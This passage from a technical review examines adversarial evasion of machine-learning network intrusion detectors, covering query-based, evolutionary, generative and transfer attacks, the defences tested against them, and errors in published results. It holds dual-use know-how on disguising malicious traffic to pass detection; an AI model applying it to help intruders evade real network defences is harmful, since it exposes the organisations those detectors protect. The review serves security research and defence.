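The Boundary attack does this by trial and error. In each round it takes a random step that keeps the distance to x the same, then a small step towards x. It keeps the new record if the detector still labels it benign and discards it otherwise. Every attempt uses queries, and many fail.

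HopSkipJump chooses its steps more systematically. It first uses binary search to find the boundary on the straight line between x and the benign starting record. Suppose x scores 0.5 above the linear detector's threshold and the starting record scores 1.0 below it, so the line crosses the boundary a third of the way from x. A query at the midpoint returns "benign", so the boundary is closer to x. The next query, a quarter of the way from x, returns "malicious", so the boundary lies between those two points. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.

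From there, HopSkipJump submits many records with small random shifts uₙ and combines the labels:

direction = (1/B) · Σ φₙ·uₙ

B is the number of shifts, and φₙ is +1 if the shifted record is benign and −1 if it is malicious. The average points roughly directly away from the malicious region. The method takes a step in that direction and then searches for the boundary again along the line back to x. Finding the boundary takes few queries, so most go into estimating the direction.

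A search that starts from a benign-labelled record can stop at any time and still have a record that evades the detector. Its attack success rate therefore means little unless the size of the change is also reported, as with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

### Evolving a population of records

Search methods keep many altered versions of a record and improve them together. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, adapted two of these methods to flow records. Both alter only the features that an intruder might be able to change, and try to maximise the classifier's estimated probability that the record is benign.

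The genetic algorithm begins with the original record and random variations of it. In each generation it picks pairs of records, cuts both at the same random position and swaps the parts after the cut. It also replaces a few random values with new ones. It then scores every record and draws the next generation at random, favouring records with high scores and always keeping the best. The loop ends when the best score stops improving or the algorithm reaches its limit.

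Particle swarm optimisation treats each altered record as a particle with a position x and a velocity v. The standard update is:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

p is the best position that this particle has found, and g is the best that any particle has found. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. Each particle therefore drifts towards both its own best position and the swarm's.

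Neither the genetic algorithm nor the swarm needs a slope, so flat scores hinder them less than they hinder ZOO. However, both need many queries. Alhajjar and colleagues set limits that allow about 100,000 scores per malicious record for the genetic algorithm and 20,000 for the swarm, although both can stop early.

### Training a network to write the records

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. In Alhajjar and colleagues' version, the generator takes a malicious record with random noise in its changeable features and outputs new values for those features. The discriminator, a stand-in for the detector, labels the result malicious or benign. If the label is malicious, the generator trains to reduce the squared distance between its output and a real benign record. If the label is benign, the generator's own output becomes its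 training target, so it has no error to correct.

The discriminator trains on benign and generated records, with help from a separate classifier. The paper's text and pseudocode give incompatible rules for labeling these records. In the text, a record gets the training label "malicious" only if the discriminator and the classifier both classify it as malicious. In the pseudocode, it gets that label whenever the two agree, even if both classify it as benign.

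A GAN queries the separate classifier only during training, after which its generator can alter any number of further records without another query. If each training step of the discriminator used one batch of records, the study's schedule required roughly 150,000 queries, or about 12 for each of the 12,828 malicious test records in NSL-KDD.

### Nine learners on NSL-KDD

A December 2024 study ran ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump against nine learners trained on NSL-KDD. One of them was label spreading, which passes labels from known records to similar ones. The study gives exact rates for only some pairs and sorts the rest into bands:

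| Learner | ASR, ZOO (scores) | ASR, Boundary and HopSkipJump (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75–100% | above 86% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 75–100% | above 86% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0–25% | above 86% |
| Support vector machine, curved (RBF) kernel | 0% | 53% |
| Decision tree | 0–25% | above 86% |
| Random forest | 0–25% | above 86% |
| XGBoost | 25–75% | above 86% |
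| Nearest neighbours | 0–25% | above 86%, with large changes |
| Label spreading | 25–75% | above 86%, with large changes |

Attacks that use only labels did better than ZOO, which uses scores, even though labels carry less information. ZOO failed against the single tree and the forest because their scores are flat. That doesn't explain its low success rate against the linear support vector machine, whose score is as smooth as that of logistic regression. Most likely, this model returned only labels, which would leave ZOO with no changes in score to measure. If so, the low rate reflects the test setup and doesn't measure the model's resistance.

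The 53% success rate for the curved kernel is also suspicious, because a search that starts from a passing record should rarely fail. Random starting records tend to lie far from the training data, where this kind of kernel gives nearly all of them the same label, so the search may have found starting points for only one of the two classes. The study also counted benign records that turned malicious as successes, so a rate near one half could mean that few intrusions evaded the model.

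Its summary describes nearest neighbours and label spreading as resistant, yet the label-based methods evaded both more than 86% of the time. The resistance lies in the size of the change. When the methods aimed for a specified class, altered records for the other seven learners stayed within 0.2 of the original in every scaled feature, whereas these two required more. A tester who capped changes at 0.2 would see a real advantage for them, and a tester who set no cap would see almost none. (The reasons for it belong with the comparison of learners.)

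All these rates cover only records that the model had classified correctly before alteration, so they aren't comparable with rates over all malicious records.

An abstract by Sharma (2024), *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describes the same dataset, attack functions and number of learners. It reports an ASR for tree-based models of about 60 to 70% under transfer attacks and close to 100% under direct label-based attacks. This is probably an earlier version of the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

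### Does the ranking hold on a second dataset?

Alhajjar and colleagues tested their swarm, genetic and generative methods on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. As a baseline, they raised randomly chosen features by random amounts, tried this up to 250 times per record and kept the version with the best score. The methods could change 29 features in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15, with no cap on the size of most changes.

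The table shows the percentage of all malicious records that each learner classified as benign, with NSL-KDD first and UNSW-NB15 second. Naive Bayes treats features as independent, and quadratic discriminant analysis is a version of linear discriminant analysis with curved decision boundaries. An asterisk marks the four learners whose combined vote supplied the score for the swarm and genetic searches.

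| Learner | Unaltered | Swarm | Genetic | Generative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine* | 36 / 0 | 94 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 86 / 22 | 46 / 78 |
| Decision tree* | 47 / 0 | 92 / 97 | 92 / 100 | 93 / 95 | 91 / 100 |
| Naive Bayes* | 41 / 33 | 83 / 84 | 88 / 76 | 48 / 33 | 80 / 33 |
| Nearest neighbours* | 35 / 4 | 55 / 24 | 68 / 65 | 48 / 4 | 69 / 11 |
| Random forest | 38 / 1 | 34 / 10 | 46 / 31 | 86 / 31 | 46 / 46 |
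| Multilayer perceptron | 27 / 1 | 44 / 12 | 78 / 39 | 86 / 54 | 39 / 55 |
| Gradient boosting | 32 / 1 | 1 / 98 | 6 / 100 | 66 / 99 | 33 / 99 |
| Logistic regression | 38 / 3 | 14 / 87 | 24 / 91 | 34 / 72 | 37 / 89 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 40 / 0 | 100 / 86 | 97 / 85 | 55 / 7 | 96 / 55 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 44 / 10 | 56 / 5 | 68 / 25 | 67 / 31 | 62 / 30 |
| Bagging | 29 / 3 | 55 / 98 | 56 / 100 | 62 / 100 | 42 / 99 |
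| Average | 37 / 5 | 57 / 63 | 66 / 74 | 66 / 50 | 58 / 63 |

The ranking of the methods differs between the two datasets. The generative method has the highest average on NSL-KDD, half a point above the genetic algorithm, but the lowest on UNSW-NB15, 13 points below random changes. The swarm method falls slightly below random changes on NSL-KDD and ties with them on UNSW-NB15. Only the genetic algorithm clearly beats random changes on both datasets.

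Even this advantage comes almost entirely from the four learners in the vote. Against them, the genetic algorithm averaged 87% on NSL-KDD and 85% on UNSW-NB15, compared with 72% and 55% for random changes. Against the seven learners outside the vote, it averaged 54% and 67%, compared with 51% and 68%. The search could use about 100,000 scores per record, but against those seven it did only about as well as the best of 250 random tries.

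Some alterations made intrusions easier to detect. Gradient boosting missed 32% of the unaltered intrusions in NSL-KDD but only 1% after the swarm altered them. On UNSW-NB15, the swarm's alterations raised gradient boosting's miss rate from 1% to 98%. The time-to-live giveaway in UNSW-NB15 probably explains part of this increase, since the swarm could change the sender's time-to-live.

Alhajjar and colleagues advise against using support vector machines and decision trees because of evasion rates above 90%. The vote that guided the searches included both learners, so the test was harder on them than on the other learners. The generative method evaded the support vector machine only 22% of the time on UNSW-NB15. The case against the decision tree is stronger, since random changes alone evaded it more than 90% of the time on both datasets.

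### What a tight limit on changes does

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras imposed much stricter limits in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. The study, first published in a shorter version in 2020, covers three neural networks trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a multilayer perceptron, a CNN, and a CNN with LSTM layers on top. The attack functions could alter only 22 of the 65 features, each by at most 20% of its original value. For a feature with a value of 6 and a range of 0 to 120, this allows a change of 1.2, while a budget of ε = 0.2 under min-max scaling would allow 24. Altered records also had to remain internally consistent. For example, the mean gap between packets plus its standard deviation could not exceed the largest gap.

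Zhang and colleagues ran five attack functions on 50,000 malicious records. Besides Boundary, HopSkipJump and NES, they used two more label-based methods. Pointwise adds random noise until the record passes, then restores the original features one at a time wherever the label stays benign. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction and searches for the direction in which that distance is shortest. With only two classes, benign and malicious, the results were:

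| Attack function | ASR, perceptron | ASR, CNN | ASR, CNN-LSTM | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.7% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 357 |
| OPT | 34.1% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 9,496 |
| Boundary | 35.6% | 20.1% | 35.0% | 29,793 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.7% | 20.1% | 35.7% | 54,093 |
| NES | 27.7% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 94,905 |

Boundary and HopSkipJump had attack success rates above 86% in the nine-learner study and 20 to 36% here. The limits on changes must explain much of this gap, because a label-based search without limits nearly always finds a record that evades the detector. They may not explain all of it, since the datasets and models also differ.

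The simplest method, Pointwise, did as well as any other with a small fraction of the queries. The query counts also contradict the nine-learner study, which reports that HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than Boundary. Both of those methods keep shrinking the change after they first evade the detector, so their query counts depend on when a researcher stops them.

The CNN resisted attacks best with two classes but worst on average when the networks had to name the type of intrusion. In the multi-class test, the CNN-LSTM had the lowest ASR under every method. So a network's resistance depended on the labels it had to produce as well as on its design.

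Success rates varied widely between types of intrusion, which the averages don't show. With two classes, Pointwise evaded the perceptron with 99% of slow HTTP denial-of-service records and none of the records from the flood tool Hulk. Five of the fourteen types accounted for nearly all the successes against the perceptron. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of records from most of the common types, and an ASR of 35.7% depends on that mixture.

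Their claim that attackers altered only "time-based" features is also inaccurate. Sixteen of the 22 features measure timing, and the other six count bytes or packets. Four of those six changed by 6.5 to 11.5% on average in the two-class test, while no timing feature changed by more than 2.2%. The study therefore cannot show that timing changes alone achieve 35.7%.

Bushur (2026), in *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested timing separately by changing the timing of packets in recorded intrusions and recalculating the features. Spacing packets at fixed intervals substantially reduced detection by Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from autoencoders, and often worked about as well as timing generated by an LSTM. Classifiers trained on both original and retimed intrusions were the most robust overall. The results support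 the concern about timing, but they come from a different detector and cannot confirm the figure of 35.7%.

### Three defences against repeated queries

Zhang and colleagues first combined their three networks and accepted a record as benign only if all three agreed. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 17 points with two classes and 9 points with named intrusion types. With two classes, only 22% of the altered records that evaded the perceptron also evaded the CNN, so a unanimous vote blocked most of them. With named types, 77% evaded both, which helps explain the smaller improvement. The combined detector kept a recall of 95.4% on ordinary records.

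The second defence was adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues used FGSM and two iterative variants to create about 3.5 million altered records, added them to the training data and retrained the networks. They write that this reduced the average ASR to 5.78% with two classes and 6.70% with named types, but their charts show that these figures are the sizes of the reductions. With two classes, the average ASR after retraining was still 16 to 18% for every attack function. The ASR of NES against the CNN-LSTM rose from 6.3% to 18.8%.

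The last defence detects the attacker's queries. Successive queries resemble one another, so the system stores recent flow records from each source address and uses a neural network to compress each record into three numbers. If a new record's average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours in the store is too small, the system can block the address. It detected four of the attack functions at their 201st query and OPT by its 208th. Adding this defence to the retrained networks cut ASR by a further 12.4 points on average with two classes and 8.6 with named types. ASR fell to zero for NES and to about 6% for the others.

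Most of the remaining successes needed only one query, so the networks had missed the original record before anyone altered it. The main source of these misses was infiltration traffic, in which a compromised machine works from inside the network. Infiltration records made up a tenth of the test sample, and about 56% of them passed as benign under every method in the two-class test. Roughly six percentage points of the original 35.7% were therefore probably ordinary misses. When the researchers restored a timing feature they had removed, detection of infiltration rose above 97%.

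Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole sequence on CICIDS2017. With retraining and query detection, ASR was zero for every intrusion type except infiltration, where it was 33.3% for four of the five attack functions. CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 come from the same research group and have similar features and intrusions, so this is a weak test of whether the defences would work elsewhere.

The query detector also produced no false alarms, but the test used simulated streams of training records. On a real network, monitoring software may contact the same server every minute and produce hundreds of nearly identical records, which could trigger false alarms. The detector counts queries by source address, so it would be less effective if the queries came from many machines.

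### Could an outsider get enough answers?

All these experiments gave the attack function the detector's verdict on every query. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attacker can infer the verdict from the target's reply, for instance from whether an acknowledgement packet arrives. This argument holds only if the system blocks the traffic it flags. If the detector only raises alerts, the connection continues and the acknowledgement arrives whatever the verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues observed that the alerts go only to administrators.

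Even a system that blocks traffic gives an attacker limited feedback. An outsider might learn that it blocked a connection, but would not see a score such as 0.93. ZOO and the swarm and genetic searches all depend on scores, so they are of little use against a deployed detector unless someone with internal access supplies the scores. A detector that reads complete flow records can block only traffic that comes after the connection it flagged, so the attacker would also have to work out which earlier connection caused the block.

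If each query takes one six-second connection and the attacker makes them one after another, an average successful attack takes about 36 minutes with Pointwise, about two days with Boundary and nearly four days with HopSkipJump. Parallel connections would be faster but more conspicuous. HopSkipJump estimates its direction from points on both sides of the boundary, so the detector would classify a large share of its 54,093 queries as malicious. If even 1% of all the queries raised an alert, an analyst would see about 540 alerts from the attempt to disguise one connection.

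In the experiments, a query is also just a row of numbers. A real attacker would have to produce a connection with exactly those values for each query, but many of them depend partly on the other machine and the network. A small unintended change in timing could flip the label of a query near the decision boundary and send the search in the wrong direction.

Pointwise and a trained generator need the fewest labels. Pointwise needs a few hundred, and the generator spreads its queries over many records. An attacker might conceivably obtain a few hundred labels from a system that blocks traffic automatically and keeps no history of similar connections. Only someone who can query the detector privately, such as an employee or a customer who has bought the same product, could plausibly obtain tens of thousands. A customer's copy may have different training data and settings from the detector on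 the target network, so records that evade the copy may still be caught there.

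## Transfer from a substitute model to the deployed detector

An attacker who cannot see a detector's output can still use a substitute model to compute altered records and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also evade the deployed detector. The target receives nothing unusual until the altered intrusion arrives, but the attacker cannot check beforehand whether it will work. Published transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

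### Why mistakes carry over

Two classifiers trained to separate the same kinds of traffic tend to have similar decision boundaries, so a record altered to cross one boundary often crosses the other. Raj and colleagues expected records computed on a neural network to fool a random forest for this reason. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed the idea as a formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

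They begin with the target's loss ℓ, which rises as a malicious record looks more benign. If the change δ is small, then

loss after the change ≈ loss before + δ · ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The attacker does not know ∇ℓ and follows the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ instead. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean distance, the best plan is to move a distance ε in that direction, which raises the target's loss by

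Δℓ = ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ ≤ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖

The right-hand side is what an attacker with full knowledge of the target would achieve. Dividing the left-hand side by it gives the gradient alignment:

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ℓ‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. When R = 1, the surrogate is as useful to the attacker as the target. When R = 0, it gives no help, and when R is negative, following its gradient makes the record look more malicious to the target.

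The small linear detector from the earlier examples has weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the malicious record scores 0.5 above its threshold. Suppose a surrogate has weights 0.5, −1 and 2, so it relies most on the third feature instead of the first, and the record also scores 0.5 above its threshold. The alignment between the two weight vectors is 3 / 5.25 = 0.57. The shortest change that evades the surrogate has length 0.218, but it lowers the target's score by only 0.29, so the target still raises an alert. Evading the target would take a change of length 0.38 in the same direction.

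Transfer also depends on the attack function. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both models here, so its records transfer perfectly, and a change of 0.143 to every feature evades both models. JSMA would lower only the third feature, by 0.25, because the surrogate gives it the most weight. That lowers the target's score by only 0.125. Spreading the change over many features can make an attack less dependent on the accuracy of any one surrogate weight.

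Alignment measures only how close a transferred record comes to the white-box result. If the target's own gradient is small, an attack built on even a perfect surrogate will have little effect. Demontis and colleagues found that, for each kind of learner, the version with stronger regularisation (a training penalty that keeps a model simple) had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Gradient sizes are not comparable between different kinds of learner. Logistic regression had the largest gradients in their test but was not the most vulnerable model.

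### Why an overfitted surrogate is a poor guide

An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training records as well as the general pattern. Its loss rises and falls sharply over short distances, and a different sample of the same traffic would put those rises somewhere else. An attack function that works on such a surrogate may find a nearby point that looks benign only because of an accident, and the target will not share it. Demontis and colleagues measure this instability as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given record when the training sample changes:

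V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples.

In a 2018 experiment, researchers trained target and surrogate models on separate sets of 5,900 images of handwritten eights and nines, and repeated the process ten times. They used a simple and a complex version of each kind of learner. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Evading a simple surrogate also took larger changes to the input, because complex surrogates could be fooled by small changes that often did not fool the target. A second test on 1,000 malicious Android apps gave the same main results.

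More recent work partly supports the case for simple surrogates. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested detectors built on large language models, in eight combinations of model and dataset. Adversarial records computed on logistic regression had an average ASR of 0.505, and those computed on XGBoost had 0.501, so on average the linear model was about as good a surrogate as the much more flexible one. The choice of surrogate did matter on UNSW-NB15, where the ASR was 0.29 with XGBoost, 0.34 with logistic regression and 0.40 with a multilayer perceptron.

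A surrogate's resistance to evasion is a separate property from its simplicity. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. It found no clear relation between a surrogate's resistance and how well its altered images transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. With about ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, but a moderate effect remains possible.

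### Eight attack functions against fifteen learners

Alatawi made the broadest comparison on flow records, using 6.3 million from NF-UQ-NIDS. The surrogate was a feed-forward neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Alatawi ran eight attack functions on it: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of Carlini-Wagner, one that keeps the Euclidean distance small and one that keeps the largest change to any feature small. ZOO and HopSkipJump queried only the surrogate. Each function produced 25,653 altered test records, which Alatawi then gave to all fifteen learners.

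PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median attack success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the learners. HopSkipJump averaged 0.53 and the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner 0.47. ZOO had a lower average, and JSMA and the other version of Carlini-Wagner had the lowest medians.

For the learners, Alatawi reports attack recall before and after adding the altered records to the test. The mean fell from 0.87 to 0.67, but the second test mixes 230,879 ordinary malicious records with the 205,224 altered ones. Simple arithmetic takes the ordinary records out again:

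ASR = 1 − (436,103 × mixed recall − 230,879 × ordinary recall) / 205,224

The last three columns of the table are calculated from Alatawi's rounded figures and do not appear in the paper in this form. Rounding could shift an ASR by about 0.02 and a false-positive rate by about 1.5 points.

| Learner | Recall, ordinary | Recall, mixed | False-positive rate | ASR | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
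| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 6% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.73 | 16% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.76 | 2% | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| AdaBoost | 0.93 | 0.75 | 7% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.67 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.54 | 0.48 | 14% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
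| CatBoost | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.43 | 0.36 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.97 | 0.61 | 65% | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Feed-forward network (the surrogate itself) | 0.92 | 0.57 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
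| Mean | 0.87 | 0.67 | 9% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

(AdaBoost and CatBoost are boosted ensembles, and extra trees are a variant of the random forest with more randomness in the thresholds.)

The paper's abstract says that a defence cut the average ASR from 0.41 to 0.03, but the body gives the starting average as 0.56. The recalls support 0.56, and so does the mean Robustness Index, which comes out at 0.68, the same as Alatawi's. An average ASR of 0.41 would have produced a mean of 0.73.

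Linear discriminant analysis shows how a small drop in recall can hide poor detection. Its recall fell by only 0.07, one of the smallest drops in the study, but 72% of the altered records got past it because it was already missing 57% of unaltered intrusions. The random forest has nearly the same ASR but missed only 3% of unaltered intrusions, so alteration did far more harm there. Both would be poor choices against these records.

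LightGBM has the lowest ASR, but it flags about 6% of benign traffic, compared with about 1% for the multilayer perceptron. On the 1,036,823 benign test records, that is about 62,000 false alarms against 10,000. Raising LightGBM's threshold until it produced as few false alarms as the perceptron might erase or reverse its seven-point lead. The perceptron's advantage over XGBoost and the random forest is more convincing because all three have similar false-positive rates.

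The index scores XGBoost and the linear support vector machine almost equally, at 0.74 and 0.73, although XGBoost missed 52% of altered records and the support vector machine missed 37%. The support vector machine also wrongly flags about one benign record in six, which lowers its score.

The perceptron's result also counts against the simplest account of transfer, that similar designs make similar mistakes. The perceptron is the learner most like the surrogate, which is another small neural network trained on the same records, so on this account it should have been among the easiest to fool. Instead, it had the second-lowest ASR. The reason is unclear, because the two networks differ in depth and training and Alatawi doesn't report gradient alignment. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras found that, with two classes, there was little overlap between the records that evaded their perceptron and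 those that evaded their CNN, which also suggests that similar designs don't always make similar mistakes.

### How the set-up shapes the ranking

Alatawi ran all eight attack functions from one software library with what the paper calls a consistent configuration. This makes the study easier to repeat, but it can't make the attacks equivalent, because the functions limit changes to the records in different ways and DeepFool doesn't limit them at all. The paper lists the learners' settings but gives no perturbation budget or average size of change, so readers can't tell whether PGD transferred better than Carlini-Wagner because of its method or because it changed the records more.

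There is good reason to suspect the second. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks that make the smallest successful change from those that use the whole budget to make the wrong verdict as confident as possible. The first kind stops just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so the target can still detect the record if its own boundary is slightly different. Carlini-Wagner with a margin κ of zero is an attack of this kind, while PGD is of the second. A larger κ would probably raise the 0.47.

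DeepFool doesn't fit this account, because it also stops just beyond the boundary yet transferred about as well as PGD. Alatawi does not explain why. One possible explanation is that the surrogate outputs probabilities, which hardly respond to changes in the input where the network is very confident, so the gradient there is tiny. DeepFool divides by the size of the gradient to set its step size, so a tiny gradient can produce a huge step. If that happened here, DeepFool's records would have ended up far past the boundary and would transfer well for the same reason as PGD's. The average distance between original and altered records would show whether it did.

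JSMA's weak transfer probably has more to do with its concentrating the change in a few features. In the 2018 tests by Demontis and colleagues, small changes spread over nearly all the pixels of an image easily fooled random forests, but the forests were much more resistant when the attack could alter only a few features of an Android app. Changing a few features is unlikely to affect most of the trees in a forest. Five of Alatawi's fifteen learners are single trees, forests or close relatives with similar recall under attack, so their resistance to such changes would lower JSMA's median.

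The ASR against the surrogate itself was 0.82, so about 36,000 of the 205,224 altered records didn't evade the model used to compute them. An attack function with a low score may have transferred badly, or it may have been set too weakly to fool even the surrogate. A test of transfer should report ASR against both the surrogate and the target model.

An attack can also cause more errors in the target model than in the surrogate. In Raj and colleagues' test at the smallest budget, the random forest misclassified several times as many altered records as the neural network that served as its surrogate. The surrogate must therefore have classified most of those records correctly. The result shows that the forest was sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but it is little evidence of whether the two models make the same mistakes.

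Finally, Alatawi used only one surrogate, so every ASR in the table measures a learner's resistance to records computed on one neural network. A tree-based surrogate could rank the learners differently. LightGBM's rank could fall the most, because its resistance may only reflect boundaries that differ from the network's. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* hints at this with its results on the HIKARI-2021 dataset, where records computed on tree-based surrogates fooled LightGBM more often than they fooled the average language-model detector.

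### From 98% to under 10% with the same attack function

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, ran JSMA on a multilayer perceptron trained on botnet traffic from CICIDS2017. The altered records evaded that perceptron 98% of the time, but they evaded DeepNet, another fully connected neural network, 4.79% of the time, and Kitnet, an anomaly detector made of autoencoders, 8.33% of the time.

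The researchers blame differences between the models' boundaries, but a second experiment complicates that explanation. It used Kitsune, a recording of Internet-of-Things traffic, with statistics calculated for each packet instead of each connection. This time, JSMA evaded the perceptron it was crafted against 90% of the time, DeepNet 83% of the time, and two other neural detectors 86% and 88% of the time. The models' designs had not changed, so the data and the features must account for much of the difference between the two experiments. JSMA evaded Kitnet only 1.21% of the time, XGBoost 7.35% of the time, and the random forest never.

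Their own method, ETA, replaces the single surrogate with a group that includes neural networks and tree models, and gives more weight to whichever member is hardest to fool. It changes only features that matter to the classifier and can flip its output. Its attack success rate averaged over 70% across the target detectors, while the best of the five methods they compared it with averaged about 46%.

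Most of ETA's advantage on trees seems to come from its surrogate. With only a perceptron as the surrogate, ETA fooled XGBoost 0.64% of the time on one part of CICIDS2017 and 3.40% on another. Attacks transferred well between random forests and XGBoost, but less well from either to neural networks. JSMA and Carlini-Wagner had only a neural surrogate in the main comparison, so the large gap between them and ETA can't be attributed to the attack functions alone.

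Alatawi's neural surrogate, by contrast, produced records that fooled XGBoost about half the time. The stopping rule may explain part of the disagreement. In the tests with different surrogates, Zhang, Han and colleagues limited how far a record could move and stopped as soon as it evaded the surrogate, which leaves it close to the surrogate's decision boundary, whereas PGD continues past that point. The datasets, features and permitted changes also differed, so neither figure is a general rate for transfer from neural networks to XGBoost.

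The study attributes transfer to shared features. It calls a feature non-robust if the model relies on it and changing it can reverse the classification. For botnet traffic, two such features were the duration of the connection and the total time between packets sent by the client. When that total time was divided into fourteen equal ranges, the malicious records all fell in one range, while benign records appeared in every range, so a small change moved a malicious record into a range that contained only benign training records.

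The researchers then measured the overlap between two models' sets of non-robust features, using the Jaccard index (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). The ASR was 35% when the overlap with a neural detector called AlertNet was 0.42, and 92% when it was 0.5. The ASR generally rose with overlap, but they compared only five models, and such a large jump for a small difference in overlap suggests that other factors matter too.

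Removing all the non-robust features almost stopped the attack from working, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen those features partly by testing whether an attack on them succeeded. More usefully, they found that a model trained only on non-robust features still scored high accuracy. Two models trained on the same recording can both learn a giveaway of the kind Flood and colleagues found, and an attack function that changes it will appear to transfer very well. The same altered records might do much worse against a detector trained on traffic without the giveaway.

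ETA also worked when the attacker had limited information. When the attacker knew 10% of the target's features, the ASR against five detectors was between 35% and 66%, and at 40% it was between 57% and almost 100%. With 1% of the training data, the ASR was 90 to 96%, but in that test the surrogate was the same kind of model as the target, and the 1% was a random sample of the target's own data. In the study's smallest dataset, 1% would be about 100 records. If so few are enough, the traffic must be very repetitive, which is one of the faults that Flood and colleagues describe.

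The researchers repeated the test on a laboratory network of twelve servers, where the simulated attacker knew half the features and a tenth of the data. Detection fell from 92–98% to 5–16%, depending on the type of intrusion. The researchers generated the benign and malicious traffic themselves, though they call this a real environment, and they altered features under constraints instead of rewriting packets.

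### A score for similarity

Tests of transfer often give the surrogate advantages that an outsider would lack. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, propose to measure those advantages with a Transferability Feasibility Score:

TFS = α · F + β · A + γ · D

F is the Jaccard index of the two models' feature lists. A is the similarity of their designs, calculated from the distance between their lists of settings:

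A = 1 − ‖Pₛ − Pₜ‖ / ‖Pₜ‖

Here Pₛ holds the surrogate's settings and Pₜ the target's. D compares the training data:

D = 1 / (1 + W)

W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1 and come from a regression that fits the score to observed success rates.

A high score means that the two models are very alike, so a successful attack is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. The score's name suggests the opposite. The regression adds to the confusion because it makes the score a prediction of success, while the interpretation treats it as a measure of how unrealistic the test was.

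Ennaji and colleagues calculated the score for one earlier experiment, which they reproduced on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used a neural surrogate to produce altered flood records, then tested a random forest on them. The forest's accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.87, but its recall on the altered floods was zero. Features scored 1.0, design −0.61 and data 0.61, for an overall score of 0.52, which they call medium.

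The surrogate read four features and the forest read those four plus two others, so the formula for F gives 4/6 = 0.67, not the reported 1.0. The two extra features are rates that can be calculated from the first four, which may be why the paper counts the lists as identical. The design score is negative, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Even a score in that range would be hard to interpret, because a forest's number of trees and a network's number of units measure different things.

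The case is also evidence against the weight that the paper gives to design. The surrogate and target had very different designs, yet every altered flood evaded the target, so shared features and data were enough. The abstract reports a high correlation between the score and success rates, but a single example with a medium score and complete success is weak support for it. The three factors are more useful when considered separately, by asking of any transfer experiment whether the surrogate had the target's features, its design or its data.

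### When the training data differ

Studies usually train the substitute and the target on the same data. Alatawi used the same records, features and scaling for the substitute and the targets, and Zafar and colleagues did the same for their two networks. Ennaji and colleagues review several other studies that assume shared data and argue that this assumption rarely holds outside a laboratory, because companies train detectors on private traffic.

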